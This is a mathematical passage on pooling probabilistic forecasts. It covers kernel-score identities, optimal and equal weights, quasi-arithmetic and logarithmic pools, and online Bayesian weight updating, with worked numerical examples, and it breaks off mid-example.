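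The disagreement doesn't depend on the outcome, so the pool's gain over its members' average score is the same whatever happens. Suppose three forecasters with equal weights put the chance of rain at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. Their squared differences are 0.16, 0.25 and 0.01, so the disagreement is 0.42/9 = 0.047. If it rains, the pool's forecast of 0.4 has a Brier score of −0.360 and the members average −0.407. If it stays dry, the scores are −0.160 and −0.207. This identity settles, for kernel scores, the question Allen and colleagues left open about how the choice of score affects the gain. The quadratic score for continuous densities satisfies the same identity, although it is not a kernel score.

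With the log score, the gain varies with the outcome, as the earlier example with forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 showed. If the pool's forecast of 0.3 is right, the expected gain is 0.118, while the disagreement is 0.102. They differ because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is asymmetric. The expected gain is the members' average divergence from the pool when the pool's forecast is true, whereas the disagreement is the pool's average divergence from the members, taking each member's forecast as true in turn.

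### The gain over the best member

From here on, Sᵢ is member i's average score over the record and dᵢⱼ is the average divergence between members i and j. The pool's average score is then

∑ wᵢSᵢ + ∑ᵢ<ⱼ wᵢwⱼdᵢⱼ.

The weighted average of the Sᵢ cannot exceed the best member's score, so the optimal pool's gain over the best member is at most the disagreement at the optimal weights. The two are equal when every member with positive weight scores as well as the best one.

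The optimal pool's average score exceeds that of any member with positive weight by exactly that member's average divergence from the pool. This is because, along the straight line from the pool to the member, the average score starts with a slope of zero and has a constant second derivative of −2 times this divergence, so it falls by the divergence.

The disagreement among members can be bounded before any outcome is known. If no pair of members diverges by more than d on average, the disagreement among K members is at most ½d(1 − 1/K), which is d/4 for two members and never more than d/2. Pooling members that barely differ therefore cannot gain much, however long the record.

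For kernel scores, Krüger's identity implies that the divergence between members exactly determines the pool's gain over the average member. Divergence only sets an upper limit on the gain over the best member, because a member can differ greatly from the others by forecasting badly.

Krüger gives the CRPS divergence between two normal forecasts in closed form. In the earlier example, the two forecasts are centred on −0.5 and 0.5, the truth is centred on 0, and all three have a standard deviation of 1. The divergence between the forecasts is 0.271, so an equal pool gains 0.068 over either one. A perfect forecaster would gain 0.070, so pooling achieves 97% of the possible gain, compared with about 90% under the log score.

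### The formula for two members

With weight w on the first of two members, the average score is

wS₁ + (1 − w)S₂ + w(1 − w)d.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = ½ + (S₁ − S₂)/(2d).

If this value is above 1, the first member gets all the weight, and if it is below 0, the second does. A member therefore gets no weight when its average score is worse than the other's by at least the divergence between the two members.

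Suppose two forecasters have Brier losses of 0.20 and 0.22, and the average squared gap between their forecasts is 0.06. The best weight on the first is ½ + 0.02/0.12 = 2/3. The weighted average loss is 0.2067, and disagreement between the forecasts reduces it by (2/3)(1/3)(0.06) = 0.0133, so the pooled loss is 0.1933. The gain over the better forecaster is 0.0067, which equals the average squared gap between that forecaster and the pool, (1/3)²(0.06). With the other numbers unchanged, the second forecaster would get positive weight as long as its loss was below 0.26.

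If the weight differs from its best value, the average score falls by d times the squared difference. Equal weights are off by 1/6 in this example, so they lower the score by only 0.0017. If the members were more alike, d would be smaller, and an error in the estimated scores would move the weight further, because the formula divides by d. If chance shifts S₁ − S₂ by 0.01, the weight moves by 0.083 when d is 0.06 and by 0.5 when d is 0.01. The average score then falls by at most 0.0004 in the first case and 0.0025 in the second.

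The formula also applies to the two events for which the spherical score had two peaks. Member A forecast 0.10 and 0.32, member B forecast 0.30 and 0.10, and both events occurred. The members' average Brier scores are −0.6362 and −0.6500 and their divergence is 0.0442, so the pool's average Brier score has a single peak, at a weight of 0.656 on A.

Because the identity is exact, the best weights can be computed from published average scores. Krüger pooled two forecasts of US inflation, one based on a survey of professional forecasters and the other on a statistical model, and scored them with the energy score because they covered two price indices jointly. For the current quarter, the survey scored −1.10, the model −1.47 and the equally weighted pool −1.19, which is 0.095 above the members' average score. At equal weights the disagreement is a quarter of the divergence, so the divergence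 is about 0.38 and the best weight on the survey is about 0.99. For forecasts one year ahead, the scores were −1.83, −1.67 and −1.70, which imply a weight of about 0.9 on the model. Both weights are approximate because the published figures are rounded, but in each case the best fixed pool is close to the better member alone.

### When equal weights are best

Forecasters often find that simple averages are hard to beat. Krüger gives two conditions under which equal weights are optimal for a kernel score:

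- all members have the same expected score;
- every pair of members has the same expected divergence.

If all members have the same score, the weighted average of their scores is the same for all weights, so the best weights maximise disagreement. If the divergence between every pair of members is also the same, d, the disagreement is ½d(1 − ∑ wᵢ²), which is largest when the weights are equal. With d = 0.06, an equally weighted pool of two members gains 0.015 over either one, a pool of ten gains 0.027, and no pool can gain more than 0.03, however many members it has.

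With only two members, the second condition always holds. With three members, it fails if two are nearly identical. If the third differs from both by 0.06 and all three score equally well, the best pool gives half the weight to the third member and splits the rest between the other two. The disagreement is then 0.015, compared with 0.013 for equal weights.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The derivative of the average score with respect to wᵢ is Sᵢ + ∑ⱼ wⱼdᵢⱼ, so equal weights are optimal whenever Sᵢ plus member i's average divergence from the whole list (including its zero divergence from itself) is the same for every member. A weaker member can therefore get the same weight as the others if it diverges more from them.

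Krüger tested fitted weights in a simulation where the outcome is the sum of three parts and noise, and each of three forecasters knows one part. Forecasts were scored by average CRPS, and the true distribution scored −0.68.

| | Equally good forecasters | One forecaster about 30% more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | −1.05 | −1.01 |
| Equal weights | −0.96 | −1.09 |
| Weights fitted to 16 outcomes | −0.99 | −1.01 |
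| Weights fitted to 125 outcomes | −0.96 | −0.98 |

Fitting the weights does little harm when equal weights are right and helps when they are clearly wrong. The results on real data were less clear. For inflation, no difference between weighting methods was statistically significant. For distributions of exchange rates against the US dollar, fitted weights improved the CRPS for the Canadian dollar from −0.1824 to −0.1807 but did not improve it for the Japanese yen.

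Since the divergences are known before the outcome, the weights can also change from one forecast to the next. In the simulation with equally good forecasters, weights based on the true expected scores given all three forecasts reached about −0.80, far better than any fixed weights. Nobody can compute those weights in practice. Krüger's feasible version predicts each member's score from the current divergences and entropies, and it did about as well as fitted fixed weights. In the inflation data, the members disagreed most in the last quarter of 2008 and the second quarter of 2020, when disagreement made up about half of the pool's entropy, compared with an average of 7%.

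### Which log-score results carry over

*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* remarks that most of its proofs use only concavity. Kernel scores are a good test of this remark because they are concave and easy to calculate with. The table covers that paper's theorems and the propositions of Geweke and Amisano.

| Result for the log score | What it relies on | Kernel scores |
|---|---|---|
| The average score has no lower peaks | Concavity | Holds |
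| A true member gets all the weight in the long run (Propositions 1 and 2) | Strict propriety | Holds for strictly proper ones |
| Dropping unused members changes nothing (Proposition 3) | The definition of a maximum | Holds |
| Members that get no weight one at a time get none together (Propositions 4 and 5) | Concavity and smoothness | Holds |
| A member that gets no weight against each rival gets none in the full pool (Proposition 6) | More than concavity | Holds |
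| No pool beats the hindsight-best score | The pool's density lies between the members' | Fails, except for yes/no events |
| The pool trails the hindsight-best score by at most the entropy of the wins | The logarithm | Fails |
| Winning probabilities are nearly optimal weights (Theorem 1) | The logarithm | Fails in general |
| A member with no weight rarely wins by a wide margin (Theorem 2) | Density ratios | Fails |
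| Lower bounds on the gains from pooling and from choosing by input (Theorems 3 and 4) | The logarithm | Fail |
| The objective is a log-likelihood | The logarithm of a density | Fails |

### Excluding members

Kernel scores have a counterpart to the log score's density-ratio test for whether a member gets weight. Let Q be the best pool fitted without member A. Moving a little weight from Q to A changes the average score at the rate

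S_A − S_Q + d(A, Q),

where all three terms are averages over the record. A therefore gets weight exactly when it trails the pool by less than its divergence from the pool. A bad member can still earn a place, but only if it differs enough from the pool.

The same expression also limits how much a fit can still improve. Because the objective is concave, no other weights can raise the average score of a pool Q by more than the largest value of the expression over all members. In the example with losses of 0.20 and 0.22, this limit is 0.01 at equal weights, and the actual gain still available is 0.0017.

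Geweke and Amisano's Proposition 6 needs a new proof, because the original works with density ratios. Treat each member's whole record of forecasts as one point, by stringing together its points for the separate outcomes, and do the same for the record of outcomes. Let a, q and z be the points for A, a rival and the outcomes. The rival excludes A when

‖a − z‖² ≥ ‖q − z‖² + ‖a − q‖².

This inequality means that the triangle with corners a, q and z has an angle of at least 90 degrees at q. The points q that satisfy it form the ball whose diameter runs from a to z. A ball is convex, so if every rival lies inside it, every pool of the rivals does too. The best pool therefore gives A no weight.

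Concavity alone would not be enough. Consider a rule for yes/no events that gives a forecast p a score of p/2 if the event occurs and p is at most ½, and ½(1 + log 2p − p) if it occurs and p is higher. If the event does not occur, apply the same formulas to 1 − p. The rule is strictly proper and concave. Now suppose that three events all occur:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
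| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With the log score and with kernel scores, a forecast that gets no weight when pooled with each of the others alone also gets none in the best pool of them all. This doesn't hold for every concave score. In one counterexample with three forecasts, A gets no weight when pooled with B alone or with C alone, but gets about 6% in the best pool of all three.

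### Hindsight and entropy

Under the log score, a pool can never score higher than the member that did best on the outcome, but under a kernel score it can. Suppose one member is certain that a number will be −1, another is certain that it will be 1, and it turns out to be 0. Each has a CRPS of −1, while their equal pool scores −0.5. The upper bound on the pool's score is therefore the best member's score plus the amount of disagreement among the members. For yes/no events, the best member's score is still an upper bound, because the pooled probability lies between the members' probabilities.

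The entropy bound fails for the CRPS because the CRPS has units and entropy does not. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be 0 or 1,000, and one member is certain of 0 and the other of 1,000. The hindsight-best CRPS is 0 and the best pool scores −250, a shortfall of 250. The entropy of the wins is only 0.693, which is exactly the pool's shortfall under the log score if the two values are treated as categories. If the quantity is measured in thousands, the same pool scores −0.25, and the bound holds only because of the choice of units.

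Theorem 2 fails for a different reason. Suppose a long list of events all occur. For half of them, A forecast 0.01 and B forecast 0.0001. For the other half, A forecast 0.009 and B forecast 0.9. Each member therefore beats the other by a factor of 100 half the time. The log score gives them equal weights, but the Brier score gives A zero weight. Theorem 2 would then limit A's winning probability to 1%, yet A wins half the time. The Brier score gives A so little credit because raising a forecast from 0.0001 to 0.01 multiplies the probability of what happened by 100 but improves the score only from −0.9998 to −0.9801.

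### The uniform example under the CRPS

The example with two uniform forecasts shows how much the CRPS weights can differ from the winning probabilities. Outcomes are uniform between −3 and 1. In the case without overlap, member 1's forecast is uniform between −4 and 0 and member 2's is uniform between 0 and 2, so member 1's winning probability and its log-score weight are both 0.75.

The CRPS divergences follow from integrating the squared gaps between cumulative distributions. They are 0.229 between member 1 and the truth, 1.042 between member 2 and the truth, and 2 between the members. The difference between the members' expected scores is 1.042 − 0.229 = 0.8125, so the best weight on member 1 is

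½ + 0.8125/4 = 0.703.

With a weight of 0.75 on member 1, the pool puts the right total probability below 0. But a quarter of member 1's probability lies below −3, where outcomes never fall, so the pool's cumulative probability differs from the true one at every threshold between −4 and 0. The CRPS penalises these differences, and moving some weight to member 2 reduces the penalty.

If member 2 narrows to the range from 0 to 1, the log-score weight on member 1 stays at 0.75, since the same member still wins each outcome. The CRPS weight falls to 0.656, because member 2 no longer puts probability above 1 and so is closer to the truth. Using the winning probabilities as weights would worsen the expected CRPS by 0.004 in the original example and 0.015 in the narrowed one, whereas Theorem 1 would give a loss of zero for an infinite lead.

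The next table adds overlap, as before, and sets the CRPS results beside those for the log score.

| Overlap | Log score: weight on member 1 | Log score: gain over member 1 | CRPS: weight on member 1 | CRPS: gain over member 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | infinite | 0.703 | 0.176 |
| 0.01 | 0.755 | 0.596 | 0.707 | 0.165 |
| 0.10 | 0.813 | 0.092 | 0.754 | 0.078 |
| 0.20 | 0.917 | 0.007 | 0.839 | 0.019 |
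| 0.25 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.906 | 0.004 |

The gains are in different units, but their trends can be compared. The log-score gain grows without limit as the overlap disappears, while the CRPS gain levels off at 0.176, since the CRPS penalty for being wrong by a few units is only a few units. At an overlap of 0.25, member 2 adds nothing under the log score but still gets 9% of the weight under the CRPS.

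Rescaling the outcome, say from metres to feet, leaves the best weights unchanged under both the log score and the CRPS. Taking the logarithm of the outcome also leaves the log-score weights unchanged, but it generally changes the CRPS weights because it changes the relative distances between outcomes.

### When every score agrees

All strictly proper scores give the same optimal weights when member 1 is always certain that an event will occur and member 2 is always certain that it won't. The pool's forecast is then w, the weight on member 1. If the event occurs with frequency π, the pool's average score is the expected score of reporting w when the true probability is π. Under any strictly proper score, this is highest at w = π, even if the score isn't concave, as with the spherical score. The argument extends to several members that are each certain of a different category.

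If the forecasts are 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the pooled forecast is 0.01 + 0.98w, and the optimal weight under any strictly proper rule makes it equal to π when π is between 0.01 and 0.99. With π = 0.75, the weight on member 1 is 0.74/0.98 = 0.755, the same as the log-score weight in the uniform example at an overlap of 0.01. Theorem 1's conclusion holds here because of strict propriety, and neither concavity nor the logarithm is needed. It fails when the score depends on how the members spread their probability within the ranges they win, as the CRPS does.

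### Weights without a likelihood

A pool's total log score is the logarithm of the density that the pool gave to the whole record, so it is a log-likelihood for the weights. Multiplying the likelihood by a prior gives a posterior distribution for the weights. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* uses this approach for its input-dependent weights but justifies it only for the log score, because the exponential of another objective may not be integrable or, if it is, may not correspond to a relevant model.

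Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every CRPS by 1.8. The best weights stay the same, but a posterior built from the exponential of the total score would become narrower, as if the record were 80% longer.

Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior*, deal with this by adding a learning rate η. Their distribution for the weights is proportional to

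prior × exp(η × total score).

The learning rate sets the balance between the prior and the data. It has no prior of its own. Users choose it, for example, by cross-validation or so that the resulting intervals cover the true value as often as they should.

For a kernel score and a flat prior, the total score is quadratic in the weights, so this distribution is normal, restricted to the permitted weights. With two members and n outcomes, the normal is centred on the best weight and has a variance of 1/(2ηnd). In the example with a best weight of 2/3 and a divergence d of 0.06, 100 outcomes give a standard deviation of 0.29 when η is 1, which leaves almost every weight plausible. When η is 10, the standard deviation is 0.09. The apparent certainty about the weights therefore depends heavily on the choice of η, even for the same data.

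A prior centred on equal weights also lets a forecaster move only part of the way from a simple average to the fitted weights. Wadsworth and Niemi tested the method in three simulation studies and on forecasts of US flu hospitalisations from the CDC's 2023–24 FluSight competition. It often did better than both equal weights and model-averaging methods.

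## Choosing a pool when the score is not concave in a linear one

Forecasters whose score is not concave have three options. They can keep the linear pool and search more thoroughly for its weights, fit the weights with a concave score and report the original one, or combine the forecasts another way.

### Keeping the linear pool

When the average score can have several peaks, the search needs several starting points. A sensible routine starts once from each member alone, once from equal weights and a few times from random weights, then keeps the best result. If no step of the search lowers the score, the starts from single members ensure that the final pool scores at least as well as the best single member on the same record. Trying every combination of weights in steps of 0.01 takes 101 evaluations with two members and about 4.6 million with five.

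Fitting with a concave score is easier, but the resulting weights can do poorly on the score that matters. In the earlier example with two events, the best weight on member A is 0.52 under the log score and 0.656 under the Brier score. Pools with these weights have spherical scores of 0.250 and 0.253, while A alone scores 0.268. Anyone who fits with one score and reports another should also report the best single member's result on the second score.

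The risk is smaller when some linear pool comes close to the true probabilities, because all strictly proper scores then favour nearly the same forecast.

### A pool for each score

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, keep the score and change the pool. Their method, quasi-arithmetic pooling, combines forecasts in a way specific to each proper score.

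Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster whose probabilities are p, and let g(p) be its gradient, which has one component for each outcome. For a yes/no event, g reduces to a single number, the score if the event occurs minus the score if it does not. The pool then takes three steps:

1. Compute g(pᵢ) for each member.
2. Take the weighted average of these gradients.
3. Find the forecast p* that has this average as its own gradient, so that g(p*) = ∑ wᵢ g(pᵢ).

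Only the differences between the gradient's components matter, because probabilities sum to one. Adding the same constant to every component therefore changes nothing.

For the quadratic score, G is the sum of the squared probabilities and g(p) is 2p. Averaging the gradients is the same as averaging the probabilities, so the result is the linear pool. For the log score, each component of g is log pⱼ + 1. Averaging the logarithms and rescaling the result to sum to one gives the logarithmic pool,

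p*(y) = p₁(y)^w₁ × … × pₙ(y)^wₙ / Z,

where Z is the total of the numerator over all outcomes. This is a weighted geometric mean. For a yes/no event, it amounts to averaging the members' log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Neyman and Roughgarden's opening example has three weather models that put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. With equal weights, the linear pool is 35% and the logarithmic pool is about 31%.

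The spherical score's gradient is the forecast vector rescaled to length one. The corresponding pool averages these rescaled vectors, adds the same constant to every component to bring the length back to one, and then rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. For forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 with equal weights, the pooled probability is 0.336.

Matching the pool to the score makes sense because a score implies how far apart two probabilities are. Under the log score, 0.01 and 0.001 are very different forecasts, while under the quadratic score they are almost the same. Quasi-arithmetic pooling averages forecasts on the scale implied by the score.

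### The worst-case guarantee

Suppose an aggregator earns the score of the pooled forecast and pays each member wᵢ times that member's score. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the quasi-arithmetic pool is the only forecast that maximises the aggregator's smallest profit over all outcomes. With this pool, the profit is the same for every outcome, and it is positive unless all members with positive weight agree.

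The table applies this to forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 with equal weights. Gains are relative to the members' average score.

| Score | Quasi-arithmetic pool | Its gain, whatever happens | Gain of the linear pool (0.3) if the event occurs | Gain of the linear pool if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.300 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Log | 0.250 | 0.112 | 0.294 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.336 | 0.042 | −0.015 | 0.069 |
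| Boosting | 0.223 | 0.263 | 0.945 | 0.024 |

The proof uses the earlier picture of G as a convex surface. A forecast's scores are the heights above the corners of the plane tangent to the surface at that forecast. The weighted average of the members' planes is another plane, which lies below the surface and has the average gradient. When we raise this plane until it touches the surface, they meet at p*, where the surface has the same gradient. The gain is the distance the plane rises, which is the same above every corner. Any other report with as good a worst case would have to score at least as well as p* on every outcome, which is impossible under a strictly proper rule.

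The same theorem shows a weakness in paying experts by their scores. If the two forecasters above are paid by the log score and agree to report 0.25 instead of their own beliefs, their combined pay rises by 0.223 whether or not the event occurs.

### Fitting the weights of a quasi-arithmetic pool

With quasi-arithmetic pooling, the pool's score is a concave function of the weights for every outcome. Neyman and Roughgarden prove this by writing the gap in the averaging inequality as a sum of divergences. A shorter argument starts from the identity

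S(p, y) = g_y(p) − max over q of [g(p)·q − G(q)],

in which g_y is the gradient's component for outcome y and the maximum occurs at q = p. The maximum of a family of linear functions is convex, so the score is a concave function of the gradient. The pool's gradient is a weighted average with the pool weights, so the score is also concave in the weights.

This removes the second peak in the two-event example. The table shows average spherical scores.

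| Weight on A | Linear pool | Quasi-arithmetic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| 0.25 | 0.248 | 0.264 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.270 |
| 0.75 | 0.256 | 0.272 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.268 |

The quasi-arithmetic pool has one peak, at a weight of about 0.70, and there it beats both members.

The theorem requires the pool to match the score. Under the Brier score, the logarithmic pool of 0.1 and 0.5 scores −0.5625 if the event occurs, below the members' average of −0.530. Switching to a logarithmic pool therefore does not guarantee a score at least as good as the members' average under every scoring rule.

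For the log score, the identity becomes

log p*(y) = ∑ wᵢ log pᵢ(y) − log Z(w).

The log score of a logarithmic pool is the weighted sum of the members' log scores minus log Z, where Z is the normalizing constant. The sum is linear in the weights and log Z is convex, so the score is concave in the weights, as it is for a linear pool. For yes/no events, fitting the weights is a logistic regression of the outcomes on the members' log-odds, without an intercept. The score stays concave if the weights may add up to more or less than one, which allows the pool to be more or less confident than its members.

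### Which scores qualify

Step 3 requires a forecast with the required gradient, which may not exist. For yes/no events, such a forecast always exists if the score is continuous and strictly proper, so the method covers the boosting and spherical scores. With more than two outcomes, the set of possible gradients must be convex, a condition that Neyman and Roughgarden call convex exposure. The log, quadratic and spherical scores satisfy it, as do the members of the power family with γ up to 2, although for γ of 1 or less the forecasts must not contain zeros.

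In the power family, when γ is above 2 and there are more than two outcomes, the average of the members' gradients may not be the gradient of any forecast. At γ = 3, the gradient's components are proportional to the squared probabilities. Two members that are certain of different outcomes, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), have an average gradient of (½, ½, 0). Taking square roots gives 0.707, 0.707 and 0, which sum to more than one. Subtracting a constant from the average gradient to lower this sum would make the third component negative, so no forecast has this gradient.

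In such cases, Neyman and Roughgarden define the pool as the forecast that, if true, would make the members' average divergence smallest. This forecast always exists if the score is defined for every forecast, including those that give an outcome zero probability, and it agrees with the original definition whenever that definition works. They left open whether the pool's score is still concave in the weights.

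The same idea helps with some scores for continuous quantities. For the Dawid–Sebastiani score, averaging the members' gradients means averaging their precisions (the reciprocals of their variances). In the earlier example with equal means and variances of 1 and 9, the pooled variance is 1.8 and the pool scores −0.588, while the linear pool scored −1.609.

For the pinball loss and the weighted interval score, the natural change is to average the members' quantiles. The loss is convex in the quantile, and an averaged quantile is linear in the weights, so the objective becomes concave in the weights. In the earlier example with two uniform members, the averaged 0.9 quantile scores exactly the average of the members' scores, whereas the linear pool scored worse than that average. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* adds that a quantile average is sharper than the linear pool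 and keeps the members' common shape when they differ only in location and scale.

### One score, two pools

Neyman and Roughgarden match the log score with the logarithmic pool, while the standard method uses the log score to fit a linear pool. The two results are compatible because they concern different questions.

Abbas (2009), in *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools*, shows that each pool is optimal for one direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The linear pool minimises the expected log score lost by reporting the pool when one member, drawn at random according to the weights, turns out to be right. The logarithmic pool minimises the members' average loss when the pool itself is right. For forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 with equal weights:

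| | Linear pool (0.30) | Logarithmic pool (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Log score if the event occurs | −1.204 | −1.386 |
| Log score if it does not | −0.357 | −0.288 |
| Pool's average loss when a member is right | 0.102 | 0.108 |
| Members' average loss when the pool is right | 0.118 | 0.112 |

Neyman and Roughgarden point out that the linear pool minimises the first kind of loss under every proper score. For the second kind, the best pool depends on the score. Kernel scores have symmetric divergences, so the linear pool minimises both kinds of loss, which Krüger considers an advantage of these scores.

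Both optimality results take the weights as given and ignore the outcomes. Fitting the weights to past outcomes is a separate problem, concave for either pool, and the theory doesn't guarantee that one fitted pool will beat the other. When a single yes/no event repeats with the same two forecasts, the fitted pools are identical. For example, if an event with forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 occurs 30% of the time, both pools forecast 0.3, with a weight on the second member of 0.5 in the linear pool and 0.61 in the logarithmic one. The fitted pools can perform differently only when the forecasts vary or there are more than two outcomes.

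### When each pool does better

With equal weights on forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5, the linear pool has a better expected log score than the logarithmic pool if the event's true probability is above about 27%, and a worse one below that.

The contrast is much larger for the earlier pair of bell curves centred on 0 and 6, whose linear pool has two peaks. With equal weights, their logarithmic pool is a single bell curve centred on 3, where neither member puts much probability. If one member is right, the expected log score is −2.11 for the linear pool and −5.92 for the logarithmic pool. If the truth is a bell curve centred on 3, the expected score is −4.11 for the linear pool and −1.42 for the logarithmic pool. So the linear pool suits members that are rival accounts, one of which may be correct, and the logarithmic pool suits members that are each partly right.

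The extreme case is a member that gives an event zero probability. If one member gives rain a 0% chance and another gives it 50%, the equally weighted linear pool gives 25%, but the logarithmic pool gives zero for any positive weight on the first member. If it then rains, the logarithmic pool scores minus infinity. One such outcome in the record therefore forces the first member's weight to zero, however well it did otherwise. In a linear pool, the same outcome only requires some positive weight on the other member.

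Low probabilities can also be informative. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One member gives them probabilities of 0.1%, 49.95% and 49.95%, and another gives them 49.95%, 0.1% and 49.95%. The linear pool is about 25%, 25% and 50%. The logarithmic pool is about 4%, 4% and 92%, because one member nearly rules out the first outcome and the other nearly rules out the second. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* suggests that this sensitivity to low probabilities may be why logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real data, citing a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues.

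The logarithmic pool also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose both members learn something that triples the odds of the event, so their forecasts rise from 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.25 and 0.75. The logarithmic pool is 0.5 whether the update comes before or after pooling. The linear pool is 0.5 if the update comes before pooling and 0.5625 if it comes after.

Which pool is right depends on where the forecasts come from. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, simulated two forecasters of a yes/no question in settings where they could derive the correct combination. In one, the question is ambiguous and each forecaster answers a different reading of it, so the average is exact. In another, the forecasters have independent evidence and start from even odds, so multiplying their odds is exact. In a third, the evidence is also independent, but both forecasters report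 log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies, so the logarithmic pool is exact. The table shows the log score lost per question, converted from bits to natural logarithms.

| Setting | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different readings of the question | 0 | 0.001 | 0.059 |
| Independent evidence | 0.062 | 0.049 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, doubled log-odds | 0.010 | 0 | 0.082 |

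Choosing the wrong one of the two pools worsens the score by at most about 0.01 here, while ignoring the independence of the evidence worsens it by about five times as much. Multiplying the odds is the same as giving each member's log-odds a weight of 1, so a fit that does not force the weights to sum to one can find this solution. No fixed weight fully corrects for evidence that overlaps only partly. With one shared observation and one private observation each, the best common weight was 0.6, and it still lost 0.03 per question.

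The linear and logarithmic pools both satisfy the averaging inequality for the log score. In *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider equally weighted pools that raise the members' densities to a power r, average them, take the 1/r power and rescale the result. The linear pool is r = 1 and the logarithmic pool is the limit as r approaches 0. They prove that every pool with r between 0 and 1 scores at least the members' average on every outcome. The inequality can fail at points where the members disagree strongly if r is negative, and at points where they agree if r is above 1. In their tests on ensembles of neural networks that classified images and text, the best r was between 0 and 1 or close to that range.

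Changing the pool cannot help when one forecast adds nothing to the other. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) combined bookmakers' closing odds for Italian football with a statistical model in a logarithmic pool, choosing the weight by log score on earlier matches. Over the next 2,660 matches the pool scored −0.9620, the same as the odds alone. With a long enough record, forecasters can fit both a linear and a logarithmic pool and compare them on later outcomes. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) estimates the weights of both from past forecasts by language models.

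### Stacking with logarithmic pools

The main practical obstacle is computing the constant Z, which a linear pool does not need. Z is a sum or integral over all possible outcomes, and a search for the best weights has to recompute it for every observation each time the weights change. This is trivial for yes/no events but can be very slow for joint forecasts of several continuous quantities.

*Locking and Quacking* (Yao, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) avoids the constant by fitting the weights with the Hyvärinen score, which does not depend on it. The method, called locking, needs the slope and curvature of each member's log density at each observed outcome. In a logarithmic pool, both are weighted averages of the members' values, so the score is a concave quadratic function of the weights. In the earlier example with bell curves centred on −1 and 1, the logarithmic pool scores 2, each member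 scores 1, and the linear pool scores 0.

They tested locking on simulated normal data with two models. One model estimated the mean and assumed a variance of 1, and the other estimated the variance and assumed a mean of 0. They ran 100 replications of four scenarios, each with 200 observations for fitting and 50 for testing. They compared locking with ordinary stacking, Bayesian model averaging and three ways of selecting one model. Locking was among the best methods on the log score in every scenario, even though it did not optimise that score.

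The design favours logarithmic pools, because a logarithmic pool of two normal distributions is normal, like the data. When the true mean was 4 and the true variance 3, both models were wrong. With plenty of data, one model's forecast approaches a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1, and the other's approaches one with mean 0 and variance 19. The best linear pool has an expected log score about 0.23 below the true distribution's, while the best logarithmic pool is about 0.03 below. Data with two separate clusters could easily reverse the ranking.

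Yao and colleagues list three limitations. The Hyvärinen score works only for continuous outcomes, and it uses the data less efficiently than the log score when the log score is available. Sampling from the fitted pool is also harder than sampling from a linear pool. They used importance sampling, which worked well in their experiments with few outcome dimensions, and left a more efficient method as an open problem.

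## Updating the weights as outcomes arrive

Fitting weights to a finished record assumes that later outcomes will resemble it. A forecaster can avoid this assumption over a long series of forecasts by updating the weights after each outcome. The theory of such methods, known as prediction with expert advice, studies the regret, which is the amount by which the pool's total score falls short of the total that some fixed choice would have earned. The guarantees below hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent picks to make the pool score badly.

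### Bayes' rule as a pooling algorithm

Start with equal weights on K members. After outcome t, multiply each member's weight by the density it gave to the outcome, and rescale:

new wᵢ = wᵢ × pₜᵢ/mₜ,

where mₜ is the pool's density. This is Bayes' rule, and the resulting weights are those of Bayesian model averaging with equal prior weights. The multiplicative update for fitting fixed weights looks similar, but it uses the average ratio over the whole record instead of the ratio at one outcome.

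Without the rescaling, each weight would be 1/K times the product of that member's densities so far, and mₜ is the factor by which the total of these weights changes at step t. Multiplying the factors together gives

m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T = (1/K) ∑ᵢ (p₁ᵢ × p₂ᵢ × … × p_Tᵢ).

The right-hand side is at least 1/K times the largest product in the sum. Taking logarithms,

pool's total log score ≥ best member's total log score − log K.

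With ten members, the total regret is at most 2.30, or 0.0023 per forecast over 1,000 forecasts. The earlier entropy bound allowed a loss on every forecast, but relative to the hindsight-best score, which is a much harder target. The worst case occurs when nine of the ten members give almost no density to the first outcome. The pool then loses 2.30 on that forecast and nothing afterwards, because the tenth member has all the weight.

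The bound improves when several members do well. Let uᵢ be any fixed division of trust among the members, and Lᵢ member i's total log score. Because the logarithm is concave,

pool's total log score ≥ ∑ uᵢLᵢ − ∑ uᵢ log(K uᵢ).

The last sum is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the starting weights from u. Dividing it by T gives the largest possible shortfall per forecast relative to the trusted members' average score. If 100 out of 1,000 members are equally good, the total shortfall is at most log 10 = 2.30 when we divide the trust among them, compared with log 1,000 = 6.91 when we single one out.

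### Two members over three periods

Suppose members A and B give the following probabilities to what happens.

| Period | A | B | Weight on A | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.889 | 0.189 |

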